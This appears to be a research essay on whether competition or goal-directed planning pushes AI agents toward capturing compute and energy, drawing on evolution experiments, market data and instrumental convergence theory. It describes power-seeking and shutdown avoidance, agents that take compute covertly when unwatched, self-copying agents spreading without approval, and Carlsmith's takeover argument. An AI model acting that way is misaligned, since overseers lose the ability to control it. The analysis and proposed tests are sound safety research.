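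Hintze ran another population from the same poor ancestor and selected only for training speed, making a model's chance of becoming a parent proportional to 1/C. In generation 17, a mutant that barely trained at all took 99 of the 100 places as a parent. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation. Similarly, agents under the token rule came to use few tokens and mostly stopped giving correct answers. But those arithmetic agents didn't need correct answers to reproduce, while Hintze's models needed working offspring.

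It is uncertain how far these results apply to larger models. The evolving models had roughly ten thousand to a million parameters and could do little besides copy their genomes. Hintze also had a real language model with 600 million parameters teach a copy of itself. After about two days of computing on a high-end chip, the copy beat random guessing on standard tests by only about a third as much as its parent did. Making a hundred better copies would take about four and a half years on a single consumer graphics card.

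A model can instead copy its own file of weights, which takes little compute, but then evolution may stop. Hintze also let small models copy their weights with random changes. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out as harmful changes accumulated, but twelve survived by disabling the line of code that made the changes, so that all their later copies were exact.

### Why these experiments tested frugality but not capture

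No agent could take compute from another in either Pilgrim and colleagues' market or Hintze's populations. The arithmetic agents were each paid for every answer they gave, and one agent's use of tokens never left fewer for the rest. Hintze's models each received the same budget, and rivals got nothing extra if one didn't use its share. The agents competed only over whose descendants would fill a fixed number of places.

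These experiments therefore resemble the separate droplets in which thrifty bacteria won, so it isn't surprising that frugal agents succeeded when waste reduced their money or number of descendants. The same agents might lose to greedier rivals if they all drew on a shared pool of resources. Tierra is the exception, because its programs could divert one another's processors, and some evolved to do so.

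### TerraLingua: turnover without demonstrated selection

*TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, simulates a world of language-model agents. Twenty agents start on a grid, where they look for food, send messages, leave written notes and reproduce if they have enough energy. They can also give energy to a neighbor or steal it. Each agent has personality traits, including dominance and honesty, scored from −1 to 1. Its offspring inherit these scores with random changes.

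Selection could favor energy capture in this setup. If dominant agents stole more energy and turned it into more offspring, average dominance should rise over the generations. The researchers measured how long populations lasted, how agents behaved and what notes they wrote, but they didn't report whether any trait became more common or whether agents with particular traits left more offspring. The results therefore show that new agents replaced old ones, but don't demonstrate selection. This experiment is still closer to a test of selection than *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), in which agents also reproduce but all start from identical prompts.

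A rise in dominance wouldn't by itself show selection, because the traits change so quickly at random. Each score has a 50 percent chance of changing at every birth, typically by about 0.3. Populations in the main version lasted 1,671 steps on average and no agent could live longer than 100, so there was time for at least 16 generations. Over 16 generations, random changes alone would typically move a lineage's score by about 0.85, if the limits of the scale didn't stop it. To detect selection, researchers would have to compare these populations with others in which agents reproduced at random, as Pilgrim and colleagues did. They could also check the published data to see whether dominant agents left more offspring.

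Aggression was rare overall, and in groups it was most common where food was plentiful. Those populations lasted only 419 steps on average. Their agents also had a longer memory of past events, which by itself cut survival to 755 steps where food was scarce, so stealing may not be what destroyed them. The researchers think the agents' general tendency to cooperate reflects how developers train language models, so a population of such agents may contain few variants inclined to steal.

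### Agents that can rob each other

The closest existing test of resource capture is a study of how morality might evolve. In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) simulated a band of hunter-gatherers with four types of language-model agents. Selfish agents cared only about themselves and about reproducing. The other three types cared about their relatives, about anyone who reciprocated, or about everyone. Agents gathered plants, hunted together, shared food, fought, and robbed one another of health points, which they needed to stay alive. Offspring always inherited their parent's type.

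Each of the 20 runs began with two agents of each type. These are the numbers of runs in which each type still had living members at step 80:

| Type | Runs with survivors, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Cares about everyone | 12 |
| Cares about those who reciprocate | 10 |
| Cares about relatives | 8 |
| Selfish | 4 |

Selfish agents did worst, even though they could rob the others. When food was scarce, some of them attacked other selfish agents, which they classed as dangerous competitors. This result suggests that being willing to take from others is not enough to succeed.

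Zhou and colleagues' result is weaker evidence about energy capture, because the selfish type differed from the others in several ways at once. Its members didn't feed their young, and newborns started with so little health that they usually needed food from a parent. Selfish agents also made poor hunting partners, and hunting is safer and more successful in a group. A type that robbed strangers but fed its own offspring might have done much better. The paper reports which types survived, not how much food each type took in, so the selfish agents may not have captured the most energy. With only two founders per type, bad luck could also wipe out a type early. The runs had no mutation, so a better robbing strategy couldn't evolve.

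### How to test capture

A test of resource capture would combine the strict controls of the arithmetic market with a supply that agents can take from one another. For example, researchers could release 4,000 tokens into a shared pool each round and let agents claim as many as they like until the pool is empty. Agents would use the tokens to solve problems with checkable answers. The more problems an agent solved, the more altered copies of its prompt the researchers would make.

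Suppose that a frugal agent spends 100 tokens on a problem and solves half of them, while a heavy user spends 400 and solves 90 percent. The frugal type gets 5 correct answers from 1,000 tokens and the heavy type 2.25. If both types start with the same number of agents, the arrangement of the supply determines which type solves more problems per round at first:

| Supply | Correct answers, frugal type | Correct answers, heavy type |
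|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens reserved for each type | 10 | 4.5 |
| Shared pool, heavy type claims twice as much | 6.7 | 6 |
| Shared pool, heavy type claims three times as much | 5 | 6.8 |

The heavy type wins only if it claims more than about 2.2 times as much compute as the frugal type, because relative intake is multiplied by relative efficiency, as Amado and colleagues found for cells. If the heavy type took over, the population would solve 9 problems a round with the whole pool, compared with 20 for a population of frugal agents. Nobody knows whether altered prompts would produce agents that claim this much compute, or whether the extra tokens would help them solve enough problems.

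The experiment would need three comparisons. One set of runs should replace agents at random, so that researchers can subtract any drift toward longer answers. Another should give every agent a fixed budget, to show whether the results depend on sharing a pool. In a third, agents could claim extra tokens but not use them. If heavy claimers still won there, it would be because they deprived their rivals, not because they did more work.

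As in tests on organisms, researchers should predict the winner from how each type does alone and include pairs in which the type with the higher intake solves fewer problems. Unlike in the arithmetic market, the number of agents should be free to change, so that intake per agent and population uptake can change in different directions. Ten runs per condition would probably be too few, since ten couldn't distinguish 443 tokens from 383.

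Finally, the researchers could vary the price of a token. If tokens were free, agents would have a strong incentive to empty the pool before their rivals did. If each agent had to pay for its tokens out of what it earned, those that claimed more than they could use profitably would go bankrupt. The researchers could then find how high the price has to be before grabbing compute becomes unprofitable.

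## What the AI industry shows about cost and energy use

Somebody pays for every token in the commercial AI market, so data from this market give some idea of what competition rewards outside experiments. Over the past few years, the price of a given level of performance has fallen sharply, while the industry's electricity use has grown quickly.

### How fast AI is getting cheaper

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The price fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini could score 75 percent on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. Prices fall about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches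 a given level, but only about 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that prices drop faster at first because companies can briefly charge a premium before rivals catch up.

Other methods show slower price declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025) put the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tracked list prices across the whole market and found that the price per token, adjusted for capability, fell by only about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. These results are compatible, because the cheapest model at each capability level can get cheaper much faster than the typical one. They also suggest a seller doesn't have to be the cheapest to survive.

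Price per token can be a poor guide to the cost of a task, because some models use many more tokens than others. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored one point below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at about a third of the cost, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026). In September, the firm found that the newer GPT-6 Astra tied Claude Fable 5.1 at about 40 percent of the cost per task. Astra cost 2.5 times as much per token as Sol, but on coding tasks it used fewer tokens than any other agent the firm tested.

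Zhu found no clear fall in the price of completing a task, adjusted for capability. But the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 and covered only 14 of the 87 models that had set Epoch AI's record low prices, so the result doesn't contradict Roodman and Bye.

### Which models customers choose

Customers don't choose AI models on price alone. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examines what they buy, using data from Microsoft and from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about 90 percent cheaper than closed models with similar test scores, yet they processed less than 30 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter in 2025.

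The average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant that year, even though any given level of performance got cheaper, because customers moved to better models. A later version of the study, which asator quotes in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, reports that the median capability score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. Programmers mostly used models close to the best available, while people who wanted role-play or translation chose much weaker ones.

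Price seems to have mattered more in 2026. *Chinese AI Models Now Capture Up to 46%* (Park, 2026) reports a CNBC finding that Chinese models, which cost 60 to 90 percent less than American ones, had processed at least 30 percent of business tokens on OpenRouter every week since February. Ars Technica (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground*, describes companies limiting their AI use and looking for cheaper models because their bills were rising.

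Customers also switched models readily during a temporary discount that summer. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use of Luna rose 13.8-fold and use of the mid-range model Terra rose 5.6-fold. Use of Sol, which stayed at full price, rose 1.1-fold. Most of OpenAI's gain in market share came from other companies' models. Nearly a third of those who tried a discounted model kept using it.

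Competition among deployed models thus appears to favor those whose work is worth the most after subtracting its price, much as the theory of market selection predicts. This can favor a model that uses a lot of compute for programming, where mistakes can have serious consequences, and one that uses little for translation. The leading models also change quickly. The ten leading models on OpenRouter in December 2025 together held only 20 percent of the market four months earlier, and none of them existed ten months earlier.

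OpenRouter handles only about 2 percent of the world's AI tokens, according to *AI Premium*, and its customers are disproportionately start-ups and programmers. Large companies with long contracts may respond less to price.

### More tasks and heavier ones

Data centers used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17 percent more than the year before, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Use at AI-focused data centers rose by 50 percent. Global electricity demand grew by 3 percent, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The agency projects that data centers will use about 950 TWh in 2030, roughly 3 percent of the world's electricity, and that use at AI-focused ones will triple.

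Over the same period, the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. Total use can still rise because

total energy = number of tasks × energy per task

If energy per task falls to a tenth, total energy use rises only if the number of tasks grows more than tenfold. A 50 percent rise would require 15 times as many tasks. The IEA reports that active users of the major AI providers roughly tripled in a year, so new users alone probably can't account for the increase. This calculation also leaves out the electricity used to train new models.

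Another part of the explanation is that people are giving AI tasks that use more energy. Making a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. Suppose a company's AI gives 1,000 text answers a day at 1 unit of energy each. A year later, a text answer takes 0.1 units and customers request 2,000 tasks a day, of which 20 are agent tasks that take 100 units each. The text answers use 198 units and the agent tasks use 2,000. The company's total energy use has more than doubled, from 1,000 units a day to 2,198, although 99 percent of its tasks use a tenth as much energy as before.

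Companies are spending as if demand will keep growing. Five large technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, much of it in data centers, and the IEA expects 75 percent more in 2026, or at least $700 billion. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This spending reflects what companies and their investors expect AI to earn, so it is weak evidence about which agents are succeeding now. Shortages of grid connections, gas turbines and memory chips also limit growth, and have kept the IEA's forecast for 2030 close to the one it made in 2025 despite the higher investment.

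### The rebound effect

Some of the growth in use may be because AI became cheaper. Economists call this the rebound effect. When greater efficiency lowers the price of something, people use more of it, which cancels part of the saving. If the extra use more than cancels the saving, economists call it backfire or the Jevons paradox.

Which of these happens depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 percent. If the elasticity is ε at every price, a tenfold fall in price multiplies use by 10^ε. Assuming that energy per task also falls tenfold, the results are:

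| Elasticity | Growth in use | Total energy compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2-fold | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 7.9-fold | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 10-fold | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 15.8-fold | 1.58 |

Total energy therefore rises only if the elasticity is above 1. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) collects estimates for cloud computing, the rental of computers over the internet, but none is specific to AI. An estimate for Amazon's early service in 2013 was 1.2, while more recent ones range from about 0.5 to slightly above 1.

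Demirer and colleagues estimated short-run elasticities for AI models at just above 1. They took this as evidence against backfire, even though elasticities above 1 can suggest it. Their estimate measures how use responds when one provider of a model changes its price relative to other providers of the same model. If a provider cuts its price by 10 percent and gains 11 percent more use, some of that use comes from its rivals, so use across the whole market rises by less. The same problem affects the OpenRouter discount, since most of OpenAI's gain in share came from other companies.

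The long-run response could be larger because it takes time to build products around cheap AI. A company might not redesign its customer service within a month of a price cut, but it could within two years. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports an elasticity of 1.42, but this figure comes from a simulation and depends on its assumptions about customers. Rebound in AI is thus very likely, but backfire is unproven. Use could have grown quickly even at constant prices, because models can now do work they couldn't do before.

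### Why price is a poor measure of energy

Price and energy use often don't fall together, although the table assumed they do. In July 2026, OpenAI cut Luna's price by about 80 percent (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026). OpenAI said that better low-level software for its chips had reduced the cost of serving its models by 20 percent (quoted in Willison, 2026). Other savings may have contributed to the price cut, but a company can also lower its price by accepting less profit. Prices can also rise without any change in energy use. According to Willison, Google scheduled two of its Gemini 4 models to double in price on December 1, 2026.

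Hardware costs far more than electricity. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. If it lasts five years, operating costs make up about 11 percent of the total. Even if electricity were the only operating cost, halving power use would cut the total by only about 5 percent.

Direct pressure to save electricity is therefore weak, as it is for most manufacturers. The pressure to save time on expensive chips is much stronger, and a model that needs half as much chip time for a task will usually use less electricity too. Energy matters more where a data center can't get a larger grid connection. If a site is limited to 100 megawatts, a model that uses half as much energy per task lets its owner sell twice as many tasks, provided there are enough chips.

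### Rising totals and selection

Total electricity use can rise even while competition favors models that use less energy, just as the chair industry in the earlier example could use more energy overall but less per chair. Cheap agents could become so numerous that they together use a lot of energy, even if each uses little. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes an estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist, but only if they run on cheap models.

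To find out whether selection favors consumption, researchers would need to know how much energy each model uses for comparable tasks and whether the models that use more gain or lose customers. They would also have to separate the effect of energy use from that of quality, since a model that uses more energy might gain customers because it writes better programs. Researchers can't do this with the industry's totals, which combine the effects of new users, new uses, training, price cuts and investors' expectations. Companies could help by publishing the energy use of individual models, and the IEA has called for more systematic disclosure.

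### Agents that try to pay for themselves

In nearly all of this market, people pay for the models and decide which ones to run. A few hobbyists and researchers have tried to give agents more independence by asking them to earn their own running costs.

*Can an AI agent pay for itself* describes one such experiment, in which the owner gave an agent a server and a wallet holding 21.50 USDC, a digital currency worth about a dollar a unit. After a month the wallet held 22.61 USDC, so the agent had earned about $1.11. The owner paid for the server, which cost roughly $10 a day. The agent's earnings would have covered less than half a percent of the server bill for the month.

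An agent named Sami did somewhat better but was also far from breaking even. *79 days 2370 spent 50 earned*, a post on its blog samiopenlife, records an average cost of $30 a day and earnings of about 2 percent of that. Much of its work was writing articles and building a publishing site for other agents, neither of which brought in money directly.

Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* gives a more encouraging account of what is apparently the same agent. It reports that a Japanese research project gave six agents $600 each and no instructions. Five ran out of money and shut down, but Sami was still running five months later. If both accounts are accurate and describe the same agent, Sami's starting money and earnings totaled only $650 by day 79, so somebody else must have covered at least $1,720 of its costs. Sami would then have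 survived more because of a generous sponsor than because it could support itself.

The clearest success is in *I gave my AI agent $50*, in which the owner challenged an agent to earn $750 for a small computer. The agent designed and sold collections of AI prompts, and its owner says it reached the goal within a few weeks. But the owner helped find customers. The agent earned $3.55 on the first day, and sales picked up after the owner's post about the experiment drew more than 200,000 views on Reddit. People may have paid partly because they liked the story, and earning enough for one computer is easier than covering costs every month. Successful experiments are also more likely to attract attention than failed ones, so the true success rate is probably lower than these cases suggest.

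*Automaton*, by AI Explorer, describes an open-source system from Conway Research whose agents can earn cryptocurrency, buy compute and copy themselves. Agents like these could spread without an owner's approval if they regularly earned more than they spent.

At the low incomes reported so far, selection among such agents would probably favor those that spend less. An agent with $600 and no income lasts 20 days if it spends $30 a day and 120 days if it spends $5, so spending less gives it 100 more days to find a customer. Higher spending would have to pay for itself before the money ran out.

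## Resource seeking as a means to an end: instrumental convergence

AI agents could also come to seek resources without any selection among them. An agent that plans ahead might work out that more compute, electricity or money would help it reach almost any goal it might have. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals would find the same means useful. It is about how a single agent reasons, so it would apply even to an agent with no rivals. Selection, by contrast, doesn't require planning, which is why bacteria can evolve to take up sugar faster.

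### Why a chess robot might want more chips

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the best-known early version of this argument in 2008. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) illustrates it with a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot needs computing capacity to run its algorithms and could spend money on chess books and tutors. It will therefore try to get more of both, which could lead it to break into computers or rob banks.

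The robot would also have reason to get resources quickly, because it could use them for longer and keep others from getting them first. A chip acquired on the first day of a 100-day project gives 100 days of computing, while one acquired on day 51 gives only 50. In this respect the robot resembles Lotka's organisms, which do better the faster they capture energy. But the robot seeks chips only because they improve its chess. Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) states that if having more resources helps you play better chess, you should try to get more. Another chip would not help a robot that already plays perfectly, and any robot has to leave some time for playing chess instead of spending it all on buying chips.

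The philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the argument. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* lists the means that Bostrom expected agents with many different goals to pursue: staying in existence, keeping their current goals, thinking better, developing technology and acquiring resources. For example, an AI that only wanted to calculate digits of pi could always use more computers, because the digits never end.

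Giving an AI a limited goal may not stop it from seeking resources. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2018) recounts Bostrom's example of an AI that has to make exactly one million paperclips. The AI can never be completely certain of its count, so it might keep using resources to check.

That conclusion holds only if checking is nearly free. Suppose a correct count is worth $1,000 to the AI, the chance of a mistake is 1 percent, and each recount costs $1 and makes a mistake ten times less likely. The first recount is worth $9, but the second is worth only 90 cents, so the AI should stop after one.

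### Counting the goals that favor staying on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a mathematical version of part of this argument. The paper uses "power" to mean an agent's ability to achieve a range of goals, not energy per unit of time, so "ability" is a clearer word here.

Suppose a robot can either switch itself off for good or stay on and settle in the kitchen, the hall or the garage. We don't know its goal, so we draw the values of these four end states independently from the same continuous distribution. Each state is then equally likely to be the best, and the robot has to stay on to reach three of them. A robot that always chooses the best state will therefore stay on with probability 3/4. With 99 rooms instead of three, the probability would be 99/100.

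The theorem starts with any set of values, which need not be drawn at random, and considers every way of assigning them to the states. If the values are 10, 3, 2 and 1, there are 24 ways to assign them. Being switched off gets the 10 in 6 of these, and one of the three rooms gets it in the other 18, so most assignments favor staying on. More generally, when one set of end states contains a copy of another, at least as many assignments favor the larger set as favor the smaller one.

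The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- The agent follows the best possible policy, meaning the best rule for what to do in each state.
- The agent's reward depends only on the state it is in.
- For the result about end states, the agent cares about its average reward over the long run.
- Every reassignment of the values counts equally.

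Trained agents may not meet these conditions. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that agents can't observe everything in most real tasks and that learned policies are rarely optimal, though they still expect their main conclusions to hold. The result also depends on the long-run assumption. If the robot cared only about its next state, it would compare being off with standing in the doorway, and with randomly chosen values it would prefer each equally often.

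The assumption that every goal counts equally is the most doubtful one, because developers don't choose goals at random. A developer who wants a robot to switch off at night will train it to do so. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify good goals, but add that it may be hard to find goals that give no incentive for harmful behavior.

Later work relaxed the assumption that agents are optimal. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes two related results. Turner and Tadepalli showed in 2022 that the tendency to seek power holds for a broad class of decision-makers that can be given different goals. Krakovna and Kramar argued in 2023 that an agent that learns a goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Turner and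 his colleagues' results still describe tendencies across many possible goals, not the behavior of any particular agent. Turner has also argued that trained policies do not optimize reward.

The theorem is also about keeping options open rather than capturing energy, and a robot might need only a few watts to stay on. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they don't prove it.

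### Useful to have but not worth getting

Gallow's main objection is that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, if an AI's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay the milk.

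Gallow also calculated what a perfectly rational AI would choose if its desires were random. It would tend to favor choices that leave less to chance, preserve its current desires, and give it more choices later. He found no general tendency to acquire resources. Favoring more choices later doesn't always mean favoring survival, either. If a safe option leads to no further choices, but surviving a round of Russian roulette leads to another choice, the AI would tend to favor roulette.

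One of his results is that random desires are equally likely to favor either of any two actions. Agents could still tend to acquire resources, because many different plans can start the same way. If an agent has 100 possible plans, each equally likely to be the best, and 90 of them begin with buying compute, it will buy compute 90 percent of the time. Whether agents face choices like this depends on how many of their plans need more compute.

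Replying to readers of a draft, Gallow said that critics should object to how he spread probability over desires, and he asked which distribution they would use instead. The request is fair because any claim about what most goals favor depends on how one counts goals.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality doesn't even require an agent to preserve its goals. If that is right, an agent may have less reason to stockpile resources, because its future self might use them to pursue different goals.

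### How much can be predicted without knowing the goal

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of instrumental convergence. He measures an agent's ability by the range of outcomes it can bring about and how likely it can make each one. If more energy or compute expands this range in every direction, an agent with any goal will prefer to have it and will accept at least a small risk to get it.

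Tarsney thinks real choices are rarely this simple, because almost all involve tradeoffs. An agent with $100 that spends $40 on compute gains some options but can no longer buy a $100 dataset.

He also proves that, without more information about goals, there is no complete ranking of situations by ability that predicts what agents will prefer. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. An agent can rule out one of them, leaving the other three equally likely, or raise the probability of one to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. The better choice depends on what it wants:

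| Agent's values | Expected value of ruling out one outcome | Expected value of boosting one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome is worth 0, the others 1 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| One outcome is worth 1, the others 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

An agent that mostly wants to avoid a disaster might therefore spend its money on backups, while one that wants a rare success might spend it on compute.

Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining nearly total control of the world. It may predict little about agents with many strong rivals, because seeking control is risky for them and rules out other things they might want. Instrumental convergence is therefore least informative in crowded markets, where selection among agents could be strong.

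Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes this method of counting end states. He imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large set of connected states in which the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep and which it can never leave. If the robot in our example could doze in nine different ways instead of being off, there would be 12 end states, and in 75 percent of cases the best one would be a way of dozing. The reasoning that implied the robot would stay on now implies that it will doze.

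Thorstad sympathizes with the reply that a sensible robot would see all nine ways of dozing as much the same, but points out that it gives up the counting argument. If the number of states doesn't matter in Dreamland, it isn't clear why it should matter in the original example. This is a good objection to using the theorem to predict what a particular agent will do. It weakens the informal argument less, since compute can be useful for many tasks however we count states.

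### An AI that pays for the ability to take resources

Gans deals directly with the cost of getting resources. In his model, humans are ranked by strength from 0 to 1, and a human of strength s holds f(s) units of resources. An AI that reaches strength y can take everything from everyone weaker, but reaching that strength costs c(y). It makes paperclips from what is left:

∫₀ʸ f(s) ds − c(y)

The AI will take everything if each increase in strength gains it more resources than the increase uses. For example, suppose 100 units of resources are spread evenly among the humans, and reaching strength y uses 40y² units. At full strength (y = 1), the AI takes all 100 units, uses 40 and keeps 60. If reaching strength y uses 100y² units instead, full strength leaves the AI with nothing. Its best choice is y = 0.5, where it takes 50 units, uses 25 and keeps 25.

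The AI in this model maximizes the resources it has left after subtracting those it uses to acquire them. It resembles the battery whose input has a price, which should run below maximum power. The model may also underestimate the resources the AI would use, because it assumes that weaker agents can't band together and that the AI uses up nothing when it exercises strength it already has.

Gans then argues that even an AI that would gain from taking everything might hold back. Suppose it can gain strength only by switching on another AI that specializes in accumulating strength. That specialist would become stronger than its creator and could take its creator's resources. The paperclip AI would have the same problem controlling the specialist that humans have controlling AI, so it wouldn't switch the specialist on. It could still safely use an AI that only does research.

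This restraint disappears if an AI can improve itself while reliably keeping its original goals, or can give the specialist a goal that makes it hand over the resources it takes. Gans leaves open whether self-improving AIs could commit themselves in this way. His argument also seems less likely to hold when there are many AIs. If a thousand of them each had an independent 0.1 percent chance of misjudging the risk and switching on such a specialist, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63 percent.

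### What trained agents do

Some trained agents have gathered resources because they seem to have learned to value things that were useful in training, rather than because of good planning or competition. They kept pursuing these things when they were no longer useful. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another learned to harvest trees as fast as possible where trees were plentiful, and then deforested new environments.

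Thorstad thinks language models are less likely to make such mistakes because they understand what keys are for. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumors to speed up the research, it refused.

This is some evidence that the model doesn't take goals too literally, but weak evidence about resource seeking. It shows what a model writes about an imaginary situation, which may differ from what it does when it can buy compute or run programs. A model that intended to take resources might also give a reassuring answer, since, as Thorstad himself notes, it would have no reason to reveal its plans.

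The arithmetic market and the hunter-gatherer simulation don't settle the question either, because neither was designed to test whether agents seek resources as a means to another goal. *The Veto Variable* calls it an open question whether the most advanced trained systems internally represent shutdown as undesirable.

A better test would vary how useful a resource is. Researchers could give a model some tasks on which extra compute helps and others on which it doesn't, and let it request more compute for a small penalty. If it requested more on 60 percent of the tasks where compute helped and 5 percent of the others, it would probably be treating compute as a means to an end. If it requested more on 60 percent of both, habit would be a better explanation. The researchers should also run the test when the context suggests that nobody is watching, since training may have taught the model to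 hide requests that people dislike.

### How selection and planning interact

Selection and planning can each produce agents that seek resources, but under different conditions:

| | Selection | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| What it requires | Inherited differences that affect survival or copying | A goal, foresight and a way to get resources |
| Whether it needs competing variants | Yes | No |
| When it leads to resource seeking | When more resources lead to more descendants | When resources help the goal more than they cost |
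| When it leads to restraint | When waste reduces copying, or overseers remove agents that take too much | When the goal is small or urgent, resources are costly, or seeking them is risky |

Instrumental convergence and selection can reinforce each other. If agents that plan ahead to secure extra compute finish more valuable work, customers will pay for more copies of them. Selection would then spread planning for resources as well as high consumption. This could produce the kind of agent that Hendrycks's evolutionary argument predicts.

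Selection can also remove planned resource seeking. Thorstad restates the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument that AI could permanently take control from humanity. Carlsmith argues in six steps: (1) people will be able to build capable AI agents; (2) they will have strong incentives to do so; (3) making the agents' goals safe will be much harder than making unsafe agents look attractive to deploy; (4) some of these agents will seek control over people; (5) this will grow until humanity has lost control; and (6) the loss would be an existential catastrophe.

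The third step implies that a dangerous agent has to look attractive before anyone deploys it. Training and customers will probably remove agents that openly grab resources, but they could leave agents that do it only when they expect to get away with it. Suppose that taking compute without permission gives an agent 10 percent more copies in each generation. To stop these agents from spreading, overseers would have to catch and remove more than about 9 percent of them per generation. That might be easy with agents that take compute openly, but not with careful ones.

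The maximum power principle is a claim about which variants persist. By itself it gives no agent a reason to do anything, so it doesn't strengthen the planner's argument. Even if selection always favored organisms that captured more energy, an AI that wanted only to deliver milk would have no reason to capture more energy than the delivery required. Conversely, a planner might be right to seek more compute for its goal and still lose to cheaper agents that customers prefer.

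An agent that wanted to survive or be copied would care about what selection favors, but this might give it good reason to use fewer resources. If an agent in the arithmetic market had known that each token cost it money and that wrong answers cost nothing, its best plan for staying in the market would have been to write as little as possible.

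## Groups of AI agents that share a limited supply

When several agents draw on the same supply, each can gain by taking more even though the group ends up with less. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a company whose AI agents share a daily pool of credits for using a model. If one agent spends all the credits by noon, the others have to wait until the next day, when the pool refills completely. The damage lasts longer when the amount left over determines how much comes back, as in a fishery.

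### A stock that regrows

Suppose ten agents share a stock that can hold at most 100 units. In each period it grows by

growth = 0.4 × S × (1 − S/100)

where S is the current size of the stock. Growth is fastest at S = 50, where it adds 10 units a period. Ten agents that take 1.0 unit each can therefore continue indefinitely. If they take 1.2 each, they remove 12 units a period, which is more than the stock can ever replace. Starting from 50, it falls to 39.5 after five periods and 24.1 after ten, and runs out in the fourteenth. The decline speeds up because a smaller stock also regrows more slowly.

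By the time the greedy group's stock runs out, the group has taken about 165 units, while a restrained group would have taken 140. The restrained group overtakes it three periods later. But if the restrained group takes 10 units a period, it has no margin for error, because the stock can't recover if it dips below 50. If the group took 9 units instead, the stock would recover from any level above about 34.

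### Why the heaviest users spread

Now suppose that only one of the ten agents takes 1.2 units and the rest take 1.0. That agent keeps all of its extra 0.2 units, while all ten share the resulting shortage. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that agents that respect a shared resource can quickly lose out in this way to those that don't.

If agents multiply in proportion to what they take, the ratio of heavy to restrained users grows by 20 percent each period, however much of the stock is left, because both types draw on the same stock. If the group stays the same size, the share of heavy users rises from 10 percent to about half after 12 periods and 90 percent after 24. The stock, which again starts at 50, runs out in the 26th period.

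In this example, selection favors the agents that take in the most until the supply collapses and the population's total uptake falls to zero. The collapse comes too late to favor restraint, because the remaining restrained agents lose their supply too.

Gianinetti describes a similar conflict between species and ecosystems. A locust swarm turns vegetation into more locusts exceptionally fast, then crashes when the plants are gone. Gianinetti argues that this conflict resolves over evolutionary time, because a species that damages its ecosystem eventually reduces its own energy supply. Humans have escaped this feedback so far, partly by using fossil fuels and partly because culture changes faster than other species can evolve. Gianinetti cites estimates that land plants now have about half the biomass they could have without human land use.

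This feedback doesn't by itself favor restraint, because a locust that ate less would starve with the rest of the swarm. Restraint can spread only if restrained individuals, or others like them, get enough of what they save.

### Separate supplies and prudent predators

Dividing the supply is one way to achieve this. If each of the ten agents had its own stock, with a capacity of 10 units and the same growth rate, an agent that took 1.2 units a period would exhaust only its own stock. Thrifty bacteria won in separate droplets for much the same reason.

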